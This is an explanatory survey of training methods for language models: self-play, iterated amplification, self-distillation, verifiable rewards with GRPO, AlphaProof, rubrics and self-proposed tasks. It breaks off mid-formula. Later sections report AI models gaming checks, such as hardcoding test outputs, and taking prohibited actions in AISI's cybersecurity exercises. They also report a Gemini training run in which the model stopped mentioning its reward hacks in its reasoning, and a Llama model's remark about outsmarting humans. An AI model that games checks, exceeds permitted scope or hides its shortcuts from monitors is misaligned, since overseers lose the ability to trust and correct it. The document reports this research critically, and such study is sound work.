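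KataGo was in much the same position as the paper player. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's anonymous matches didn't measure how well it would play against opponents who could study it.

The Stratego match was a better test. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. Still, a person gets much less practice from 20 games than a program gets from training against a frozen copy, and the attack on KataGo needed that kind of training. Even a trained attacker can only establish a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might succeed where it fails.

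### Partners and third players

The guarantee no longer holds when players have to cooperate. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must choose left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. One self-play run may settle on left and another on right. An agent from either run always scores 1 with copies of itself, but always scores 0 with an agent from the other run. Both conventions are equilibria, and the reward does not favor the one that strangers use.

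With three players, even a zero-sum game may have no safe policy. Suppose each player picks heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player loses 2 points and the others gain 1 each. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing alone. But two players who secretly share a coin toss can always match each other. The third then differs half the time and loses an average of 1 point per game, whatever its policy.

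Self-play can still work well in such games. Sokota and colleagues' methods set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best previous programs at dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. But the designer has to test the agent with the partners and opponents it will meet.

Schemes in which one model invents tasks for another also lack this guarantee. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that the proposer gets the highest reward by keeping the solver's success rate at a particular level. A clever enough proposer can do that with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, and progress then stops.

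## Imitating an improved version of oneself where there is no game to win

AlphaGo Zero improved by imitating its own search, which could separate good moves from bad because every game of Go has a winner. A city choosing between two transit system designs has no comparable way to tell which is better. Finding out how well a design works might take ten years, and the plans are too complicated for one person to judge reliably. A model that learned to imitate people's judgements would repeat their mistakes.

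Paul Christiano, who had led the research on learning from comparisons, proposed a training loop called iterated amplification for tasks where there is no game to win. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as closely related to Expert Iteration, but without an outside reward. A person working with several copies of a model replaces Expert Iteration's search, and the model learns to imitate what they produce together.

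### How iterated amplification works

The person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, then keep splitting these questions until they are as simple as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

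Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model, X, and uses its replies to write an answer. A program records each subquestion and the final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict what the person would ask and how the person would combine the replies.
3. The second model takes over the person's role and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
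4. X trains to give these answers directly, from the question alone.

As X improves, the copies give better replies, so the combined answers improve and X has something better to imitate. The second model saves human effort because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

### One question through two rounds

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper amounts to following directions between boxes. Each box holds a slip with the number of the next box, and no two slips have the same number. Suppose the slips lead from box 5 to 2, from 2 to 7, from 7 to 1 and from 1 to 4. The task is to find the box reached by following four slips from box 5. X sees all the slips at once, while the person can only look them up one at a time. The person's rule is to split a long journey in half.

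In the first round, the person asks X where two slips lead from box 5. X is untrained and names a random box, so the answer to the full question is useless. But the person can answer two-slip questions without X, in this case by looking up that 5 leads to 2 and 2 leads to 7. X trains on many such answers, for different sets of slips, until it can answer two-slip questions itself.

In the second round, the person again asks X where two slips lead from box 5, and X correctly replies 7. The person then asks where two slips lead from box 7, and X replies 4. The combined answer, that four slips lead from box 5 to box 4, is correct. X trains on this answer and others like it, and learns to answer four-slip questions directly, without stopping halfway.

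Each round doubles the length of the journey that X can handle. After five rounds X can follow up to 63 slips, although the person asks at most two subquestions and looks up one extra slip when the number is odd. Actual training has no separate rounds, but X still learns the short journeys first.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on this task, with up to 64 boxes, and on four others, including finding the shortest route through a network. A hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person. For comparison, they trained the same kind of neural network on the correct answers.

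Iterated amplification learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers. It needed at most modestly more training steps than the ordinary network, and about twice as much computation per question. The ordinary network needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification consulted the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. If people did the splitting, that difference could make an otherwise unaffordable task practical.

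The experiments didn't test the hardest parts, which are whether people can split real questions usefully and whether a model can learn to imitate them when the splits are messy. The training questions also have to include every kind of subquestion that comes up. This was easy in the toy tasks, but for a real task the designer would have to ensure it.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) presents AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for this approach. The two methods match closely in every row of the table except the last.

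| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | The network's move probabilities | The model's direct answer |
| Slower, better answer | A tree search that calls the network many times | A person who splits the question among copies of the model |
| What the model imitates | The search's choices | The combined answer |
| Outside check | The result of the game | None |

Christiano deliberately left out the outside check because it is so hard to find a reward function that faithfully captures what people want. In iterated amplification, the goal is contained in how the person combines the replies. For example, someone comparing transit designs has to decide how much a lower construction cost matters relative to a shorter wait for the bus, and the model is meant to learn these judgements along with the skill.

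But the result of the game also keeps AlphaGo Zero's estimates accurate. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that even a game of random moves ends with a winner, which provides information that iterated amplification lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this had partly motivated the experiments. In the box task, correct look-ups provide some of the missing information, because every answer ultimately depends on them. A transit plan also depends on facts, such as current passenger numbers, but no fact shows whether the person weighed them sensibly.

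*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, contains a detailed criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines a Go network whose moves get better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Repeatedly training a new network to reach the previous one's conclusions faster would lead to the moves the first network eventually settles on. Without game results, nothing would show that those moves lose. Christiano accepted that iterated amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but expected people who did so to reach good enough answers.

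### Errors that compound

Each model imitates a team of earlier imitations, so mistakes can build up. Suppose X reproduces the combined answers correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. A correct four-slip answer then requires two correct two-slip answers and one correct imitation, so its accuracy is 0.99³, or 97 per cent. For 32 slips the accuracy is 0.99³¹, or 73 per cent.

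Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, with the combined answers at each level slightly less accurate than X's own answers one level below. Further training can reduce the errors at every level, and a split can include checks. In the shortest-route task, the splitting program checked whether the proposed first stop was next to the starting point and refused to answer if it wasn't. Such checks are possible only where part of an answer is easy to verify.

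Yudkowsky was more concerned about the kind of errors the imitation makes. A copy that behaves exactly like a trustworthy person, only slightly less clever, should be safe, but if people merely can't tell the copy from that person, it might do harm in ways they can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. In the proposed solution, the person and the copies work together to inspect how the model they are training reaches its decisions. Together, they should be more capable than that model. A separate search looks for situations in which the model behaves badly. Christiano called both hard problems.

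### Tasks that may not divide

Yudkowsky also doubted that small pieces of work could add up to a deep insight. If workers each lived for one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening, it is hard to see how any number of them could invent a method that requires calculus, unless they blindly followed steps that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then offer no protection, because none of them would recognise a harmful plan.

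Christiano and colleagues argue that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something better to imitate. The copies can work one after another, and unlike human colleagues they have no rival interests. This answers the objection that splitting wastes effort, but not the objection that some ideas are too big for any single copy. Some work divides well, as on an assembly line, but iterated amplification needs every essential part of a task to divide. Christiano suggested testing simple tasks on which the two sides expected different results. In its *Factored Cognition* project, the research organisation Ought asked which tasks would stay out of reach.

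### A teacher that has seen how the question was made

Another way to get a better version of a model is to give it extra information. In self-distillation, two copies of a model serve as teacher and student. The student receives only a question and writes an answer. The teacher also receives a hint, such as a worked solution, and predicts probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer. The student then trains to match those probabilities.

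Suppose the question asks when the director of a certain film was born. The student is about to search for information and gives the next word a probability of 0.6 of being "release" and 0.4 of being "director". The teacher, who has seen the solution, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38,

and training reduces it by moving probability towards "director". Where the hint makes no difference, the two copies already agree. The student therefore gets guidance at the particular words where it went wrong, which a sparse reward for the final answer can't provide.

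Somebody normally has to supply the hints, but *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets them from an examiner, a model that writes its own questions. The examiner starts with a fact and searches Wikipedia, working backwards to a question that has the fact as its answer. For the film question, it might start with a birth date, find the director and then find the film. The record of its searches becomes the teacher's hint. The student also earns a reward for giving the same answer as the examiner.

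Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of questions, using small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. These are the average scores for one with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8 |
| Self-written questions, no teacher | 37.9 |
| Teacher sees only the answer | 37.7 |
| Teacher sees half the search record | 39.0 |
| Teacher sees the whole search record | 39.6 |

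Most of the improvement came from training with a search engine on questions the model wrote itself, and the teacher added 1.7 points. Giving the teacher the answer didn't help, presumably because the answer doesn't show what to search for. Dr.Zero, an earlier system without a teacher, scored 38.0, as did Search-R1, which learned from human-labelled questions. Two-thirds of π-Play's lead over Dr.Zero came from one of the seven sets.

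The teacher may help mainly by speeding up training. With two of the three models tested, one round of π-Play did about as well as three rounds of Dr.Zero. With the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, one round of π-Play scored 36.4 and three rounds of Dr.Zero scored 39.3. Progress had largely levelled off by the third round.

During training, the examiner's answer counts as correct. The search engine gives that answer some basis in fact, but if the examiner misread an article, training would reward the student for repeating the mistake.

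### Learning from topic names alone

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) removed the search engine too. They gave Google's Gemma 4 models only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". Each model wrote a question on the topic, along with some reasoning and an answer, which became the teacher's hint.

The program kept a question only if the model reached the same answer again without seeing its earlier work, both for the original question and for a reworded version. It also discarded a question if the student already gave that answer on every attempt.

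The smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many academic subjects, rose from 37.5 to 47.7 per cent when it answered immediately, but only from 69.9 to 71.1 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to give immediately the answers it could already reach by writing out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score with reasoning rose from 72.7 to 80.9. However, training on three subject areas together lowered the model's score on a harder maths test, MATH-500, from 56.5 to 51.6.

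Wrong hints did surprisingly little damage to the self-distilled model. With both filters off, the researchers replaced 75 per cent of the answers with wrong ones. The model's MMLU score fell from 42.7 to 40.8, still above its score before training, while the score of a model trained to copy the answers directly fell from 38.8 to 33.1. Unlike a model that copies the hint, the teacher can draw on its own knowledge when the hint is wrong.

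The improvement comes from knowledge the model already has, and the model judges its questions only by whether its answers agree. If it consistently uses the wrong formula, it will get the same wrong answer however it words the question, and the filters will let it through. Sick and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave for future work the problem of deciding when to stop training without labelled answers.

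### Learning from one's own team

The closest of the 2026 methods to iterated amplification is Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, or MASS. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tested it on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy on past share prices and writing a report. Their model was Qwen3.6-27B, and one cycle works as follows:

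1. For each task, the model writes a workflow: a plan that divides the work among copies of itself and specifies what each copy does, in what order, and what it reports back.
2. The copies carry out the plan. The model compares the result with the best so far, explains which is better and why, and revises the plan.
3. After several revisions, the copies carry out the best plan 18 times. The model compares the results in pairs and ranks them.
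4. The model trains on the full record of the 15 best attempts, with the plan removed from the instructions.

In iterated amplification, a person decides how to split the question, and the trained model learns to answer without splitting it. In MASS, the model splits the question itself and learns to work in a team without being told to. The original model handed work to a copy of itself in only 1 of 110 attempts without a plan. This rose to 48 attempts after one cycle and 87 after two.

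After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original on four public research benchmarks. Part of this gain came from shorter output. On DSBench, a data analysis test, the score rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so the model must have used at least a tenth fewer tokens. On MLR-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. There was no gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2.

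The model did all the judging during training. Two outside judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the teams' work to a single copy's in 85 per cent of judgements, so the model was learning from something better than its usual work. MASS did not use their verdicts. The teams used about 2.4 times as many tokens, but length doesn't fully explain the difference, because the judges still preferred the teams' work 80 per cent of the time on ten pairs of attempts of similar length.

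On three tasks left out of training, the outside judges preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 53.9 per cent of decided comparisons after one cycle and 69.9 per cent after two. Three tasks are too few to show how widely the gain applies, and GPT-5.5 also wrote them.

The model's own verdicts agreed with those of the outside judges 73 per cent of the time before training and 93 per cent after two cycles, although it had trained only on doing the tasks. Lee and colleagues also found that replacing only the judge in the original loop with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the judge and the planner, so they consider planning the greater bottleneck. But they measure good judgement by agreement with two other language models, so they would miss any mistake that all three share.

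## Automatic checkers as rewards: DeepSeek-R1 and after

In MASS, the model had to judge its own teams' work because a research report has no answer key. For many tasks in mathematics and programming, a program can check the work by comparing a final answer with the known one, running code against a suite of tests, or checking every step of a formal proof. A reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward. It is usually sparse, with 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, much like the result of a game.

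These checks differ in how much they cover. Comparing answers doesn't check the reasoning that led to them, and a test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to test. A proof checker verifies every step, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved.

### Training on the solutions that came out right

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a simple training loop around an answer key, inspired by Expert Iteration:

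1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the solutions with correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The original model trains on everything the program kept. The resulting model starts the next round.

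The model thus trains on its own answers, excluding those that don't match the answer key. Step 3 is there because a model that trains only on its own successes stops improving once it can't solve any new questions.

The researchers tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life from CommonsenseQA and school maths problems from GSM8K.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
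|---|---|---|
| None, only worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| On correct answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone. Hints helped much less on GSM8K, where they added 0.5 per cent of the training questions to the data.

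Checking only the final answer rewards lucky guesses as well as good reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40 per cent of five-way questions and guesses on the rest, getting another 12 per cent of the total right. Then 12 of every 52 solutions the program keeps, or 23 per cent, contain bad reasoning. On yes-or-no questions the share would be 30 in 70, or 43 per cent. Zelikman and colleagues name such questions as a weakness of the method. They also found that sampling more randomly made the model worse, because it produced more correct answers from faulty reasoning.

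The loop needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, couldn't get started even on addition.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

STaR uses wrong solutions only to decide where to give hints, while reinforcement learning can also make those solutions less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a large scale with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model trained on text but without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions.

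The reward had two equally weighted parts. The model earned the accuracy reward when its final answer matched the known one or its code passed test cases. It earned the format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. Neither part rated the reasoning itself, because the researchers suspected that human ways of solving problems might limit what the model could discover.

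DeepSeek decided against a learned reward model for these tasks because, in its experience, the policy came to exploit such models during long training runs. Gao and colleagues had already measured this over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

### Comparing answers to the same question

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then gave answer i an advantage of

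Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

With eight answers of which two are correct, and leaving out the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct answer gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other groups of eight give:

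| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare correct answer has a large effect on training, but the model learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right. The designers therefore have to supply questions that it gets right only some of the time.

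The format reward has no effect on the advantages when every answer earns it. If one of the six wrong answers in the example also breaks the format, and correctness and format are each worth 1, the correct answers get a reward of 2, the other five wrong answers get 1, and the badly formatted one gets 0. Their advantages become +1.46, −0.21 and −1.88.

The algorithm also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Leaving out a penalty for moving away from a reference model, it maximises the average of

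min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of 1.73, making a correct answer 20 per cent more likely raises its term from 1.73 to 2.08. Any further increase adds nothing.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that uses less memory. PPO trains a second network to predict the return, whereas this method uses the group's average instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method often needs far more answers per question, because it calculates each answer's advantage only by comparison with the others.

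The method doesn't determine which part of an answer was good. Every word of a correct solution gets the same advantage, even in detours and errors that the model later corrected. The Dota 2 agents had the same difficulty when they were rewarded only for winning, and in both cases a large number of attempts made up for it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, with 512 in each of 10,400 steps.

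### What the training achieved

During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Choosing the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Both scores were far above the human competitors' average. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward did not depend on length or checking.

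The model's starting score was 15.6 per cent, so it already produced some correct answers for training to reinforce. Guo and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely latent in the original model, and that bringing it out required hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation.

The reward did not measure readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This hand-written term slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

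DeepSeek also wanted the model to write well and answer general questions. No rule could check these tasks, so it used reward models for them. To limit reward hacking, it included the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. Over all the added stages, the score on this test rose from 24.7 to 87.6 per cent, while the AIME score barely changed, from 77.9 to 79.8.

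Later models score much higher than these, but the method has changed less. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula for the advantage, with a reward of 1 or 0. So does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools while solving maths problems and drops the penalty for diverging from the reference model. By early 2025, DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took too long to run.

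### AlphaProof

A faulty argument can still reach a correct final answer, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AlphaProof treats proving theorems in Lean as a game. The state is what AlphaProof has established so far and what it still has to prove, and each action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests actions and estimates the return, and a tree search uses both.

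The reward is −1 for every tactic, so a proof of 12 tactics has a return of −12. The reward function has no term for correctness, but an attempt ends only when Lean accepts the proof or time runs out, so the quickest way to stop losing points is to finish a valid proof. When a proof splits into separate goals, the return counts only the longest branch, so two goals that take 5 and 3 tactics give −5 instead of −8.

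AlphaProof needed many different problems to train on, but people had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. The wrong translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could try either to prove or to disprove each statement. Before this stage, the network had learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and from about 300,000 human-written proof steps.

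At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it reached a silver-medal score, the first medal-level result by an AI system. The solutions took days, far longer than the human contestants had.

For the hardest problems, the system generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before trying again. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips. Reinforcement learning on proofs has also spread beyond specialised provers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists theorem-proving data among the data used to train a general language model.

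Lean guarantees only that the proof matches the formal statement. If a translator accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a short proof of a worthless theorem. Such an error does little harm during training but could mislead someone who relies on the result. People wrote the formal statements for the benchmarks by hand.

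### Passing the check without doing the task

Test suites for code leave more room for cheating. A model asked to write a sorting function could return stored answers for the three lists in the tests instead of sorting them. If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth cheats this way, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve honestly.

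The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks, according to a report that Cawley describes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Tests of finished models don't show how much of any cheating came from training on automatic checks.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found cheating in every leading model it tested on cybersecurity exercises. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions.

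AISI searched the records for cheating with a language model, which may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own review of past tests. Among other kinds of cheating, NIST looked for agents that solved a task with information they weren't supposed to have. For example, an agent that is supposed to fix a bug might look up the published fix. The code would then pass every test, so finding this cheating requires looking at how the agent produced the code.

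### A penalty on the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a shortcut often appears in that reasoning before the model takes it. This helps people detect cheating, but only if training doesn't discourage the model from writing about shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by mentioning its cheating less, and it mostly stopped mentioning it.

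Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have found fewer hacks, even though the total had increased.

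It was a single small run that wasn't part of any released model. But in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them. The simulated gripper had similarly learned to look successful because its evaluators rewarded appearances.

### Making an open-ended task checkable

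A summary or a story has no correct answer to compare it with. One workaround is to build a game with a checkable answer, in which playing well requires doing the original task well. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes one such method, SpyRL, in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026).

Several copies of a model each summarise a report, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with important passages hidden. The copies then read one another's summaries and vote on who the spy is. The program chose the spy, so it can mark every vote as right or wrong. It also gives a lower reward to copies whose summaries attracted more suspicion, on the assumption that a summary with gaps looks like the spy's.

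The researchers tested the method on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On a set of government reports, the smaller model's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 30.2 to 36.7. They also applied the method to creative writing. In a blind test of 400 samples, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's 80 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 85 per cent on another.

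Only the votes are strictly verifiable. The reward for writing depends on what other copies of the model flag as suspicious, so a flaw that none of them flags doesn't lower the reward. The blind test is important evidence because people could have noticed flaws that the copies missed.

### Rubrics

A more direct approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer with points for each. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of points earned. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each medical or scientific question its own rubric, which a language model wrote with the help of a reference answer. Training on these rubrics with GRPO worked better than training on a single overall score from a judge.

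A rubric gives the judge narrower questions, which should make its verdicts more consistent and easier for people to check. But the judge can still be wrong, and a policy can learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. For example, if a rubric gives points for mentioning side effects, an answer can earn those points with a long list that omits the dangerous one.

Rubrics also bring back the hand-written reward. A person, or a language model as in Eureka, again chooses the terms and their weights. The terms are now written in ordinary language and can differ for each question, but the program still adds them up, as with the driving rewards.

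For example, a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a high fever, and the designer writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help immediately | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why a fever is serious at this age | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains how to take the temperature again | 2 | 0 | 2 |
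| Has a kind tone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Answer B leaves out the vital advice but earns the same reward as answer A, which gives it, even though each weight looks reasonable. Raising the first criterion to 10 points gives A 12 points out of 17 and B only 7. But if no answer in a group tells the parent to get help, GRPO compares the answers only on the remaining criteria, and the model learns to give the wrong advice more thoroughly and kindly.

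## Models that set their own problems: Absolute Zero and its successors

Training against a checker also requires a supply of questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If the model solves a question 25 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of GRPO's groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. At a success rate of 1 or 99 per cent, only 8 per cent do. As the model improves, useful questions become too easy, and someone has to find harder ones. Since 2025, several research groups have used models to write the questions, with a proposer inventing tasks and a solver attempting them.

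### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both roles to a single language model. Its tasks are small Python puzzles, each made of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program squares a number, the input is 3 and the output is 9. The model trains on three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 9, find an input. Both 3 and −3 are correct, because the Python interpreter runs the program on the answer and compares the outputs.
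- **Induction:** given a short description and some examples, such as 1 → 1 and 2 → 4, write the program. The interpreter tests it on examples that the solver hasn't seen.

One round works as follows:

1. For deduction and abduction, the model sees some of its earlier puzzles and writes a different program and input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
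2. The interpreter runs the program to get the output. A filter discards programs that fail, use risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the new puzzles, and the interpreter checks its answers.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model using the rewards from both roles.

The researchers supplied one puzzle to start with, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model could have started without it.

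The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts at its puzzle that succeed:

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Success rates of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 therefore earn 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The formula seems to favour puzzles that the solver almost never gets right, but in a handful of attempts such puzzles usually look impossible and earn nothing. With eight attempts and a true success rate of p, the average reward is

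(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about 0.26. When p is 0.02, it is only 0.13.

### Self-written puzzles against curated problems

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six maths benchmarks. These are average scores for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, along with models that other groups had trained on problems curated by people:

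| Starting model | Training | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 maths problems (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 problems (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
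| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 coding problems (AceCoder) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The Coder version beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points overall. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points below it when started from the same model. These results suggest that self-written puzzles worked about as well as curated problems. The maths gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points are more surprising, since Absolute Zero's training used only code.

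Larger coder models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, improved by only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on curated maths problems.

It is less clear how much the proposer's reward contributes. When the researchers trained only the solver role and prompted the model for puzzles, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Not showing the proposer earlier puzzles lowered the score more, by 3 points. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) analysed the same system and concluded that the proposer is critical because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult questions. The two findings are compatible if a model can propose useful puzzles with little training in that role.

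The Llama version sometimes produced alarming reasoning, once writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. A few examples can't show whether the training caused these remarks or whether the model would have acted on them. But the reward depended only on the puzzles and their answers, so it did not discourage such reasoning.

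### R-Zero: no interpreter

Outside programming, few questions have answers that an interpreter can compute. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) works without an interpreter, starting with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The copies take turns training, with one fixed while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). *R-Zero* treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct.

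The challenger's reward, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reuses, is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

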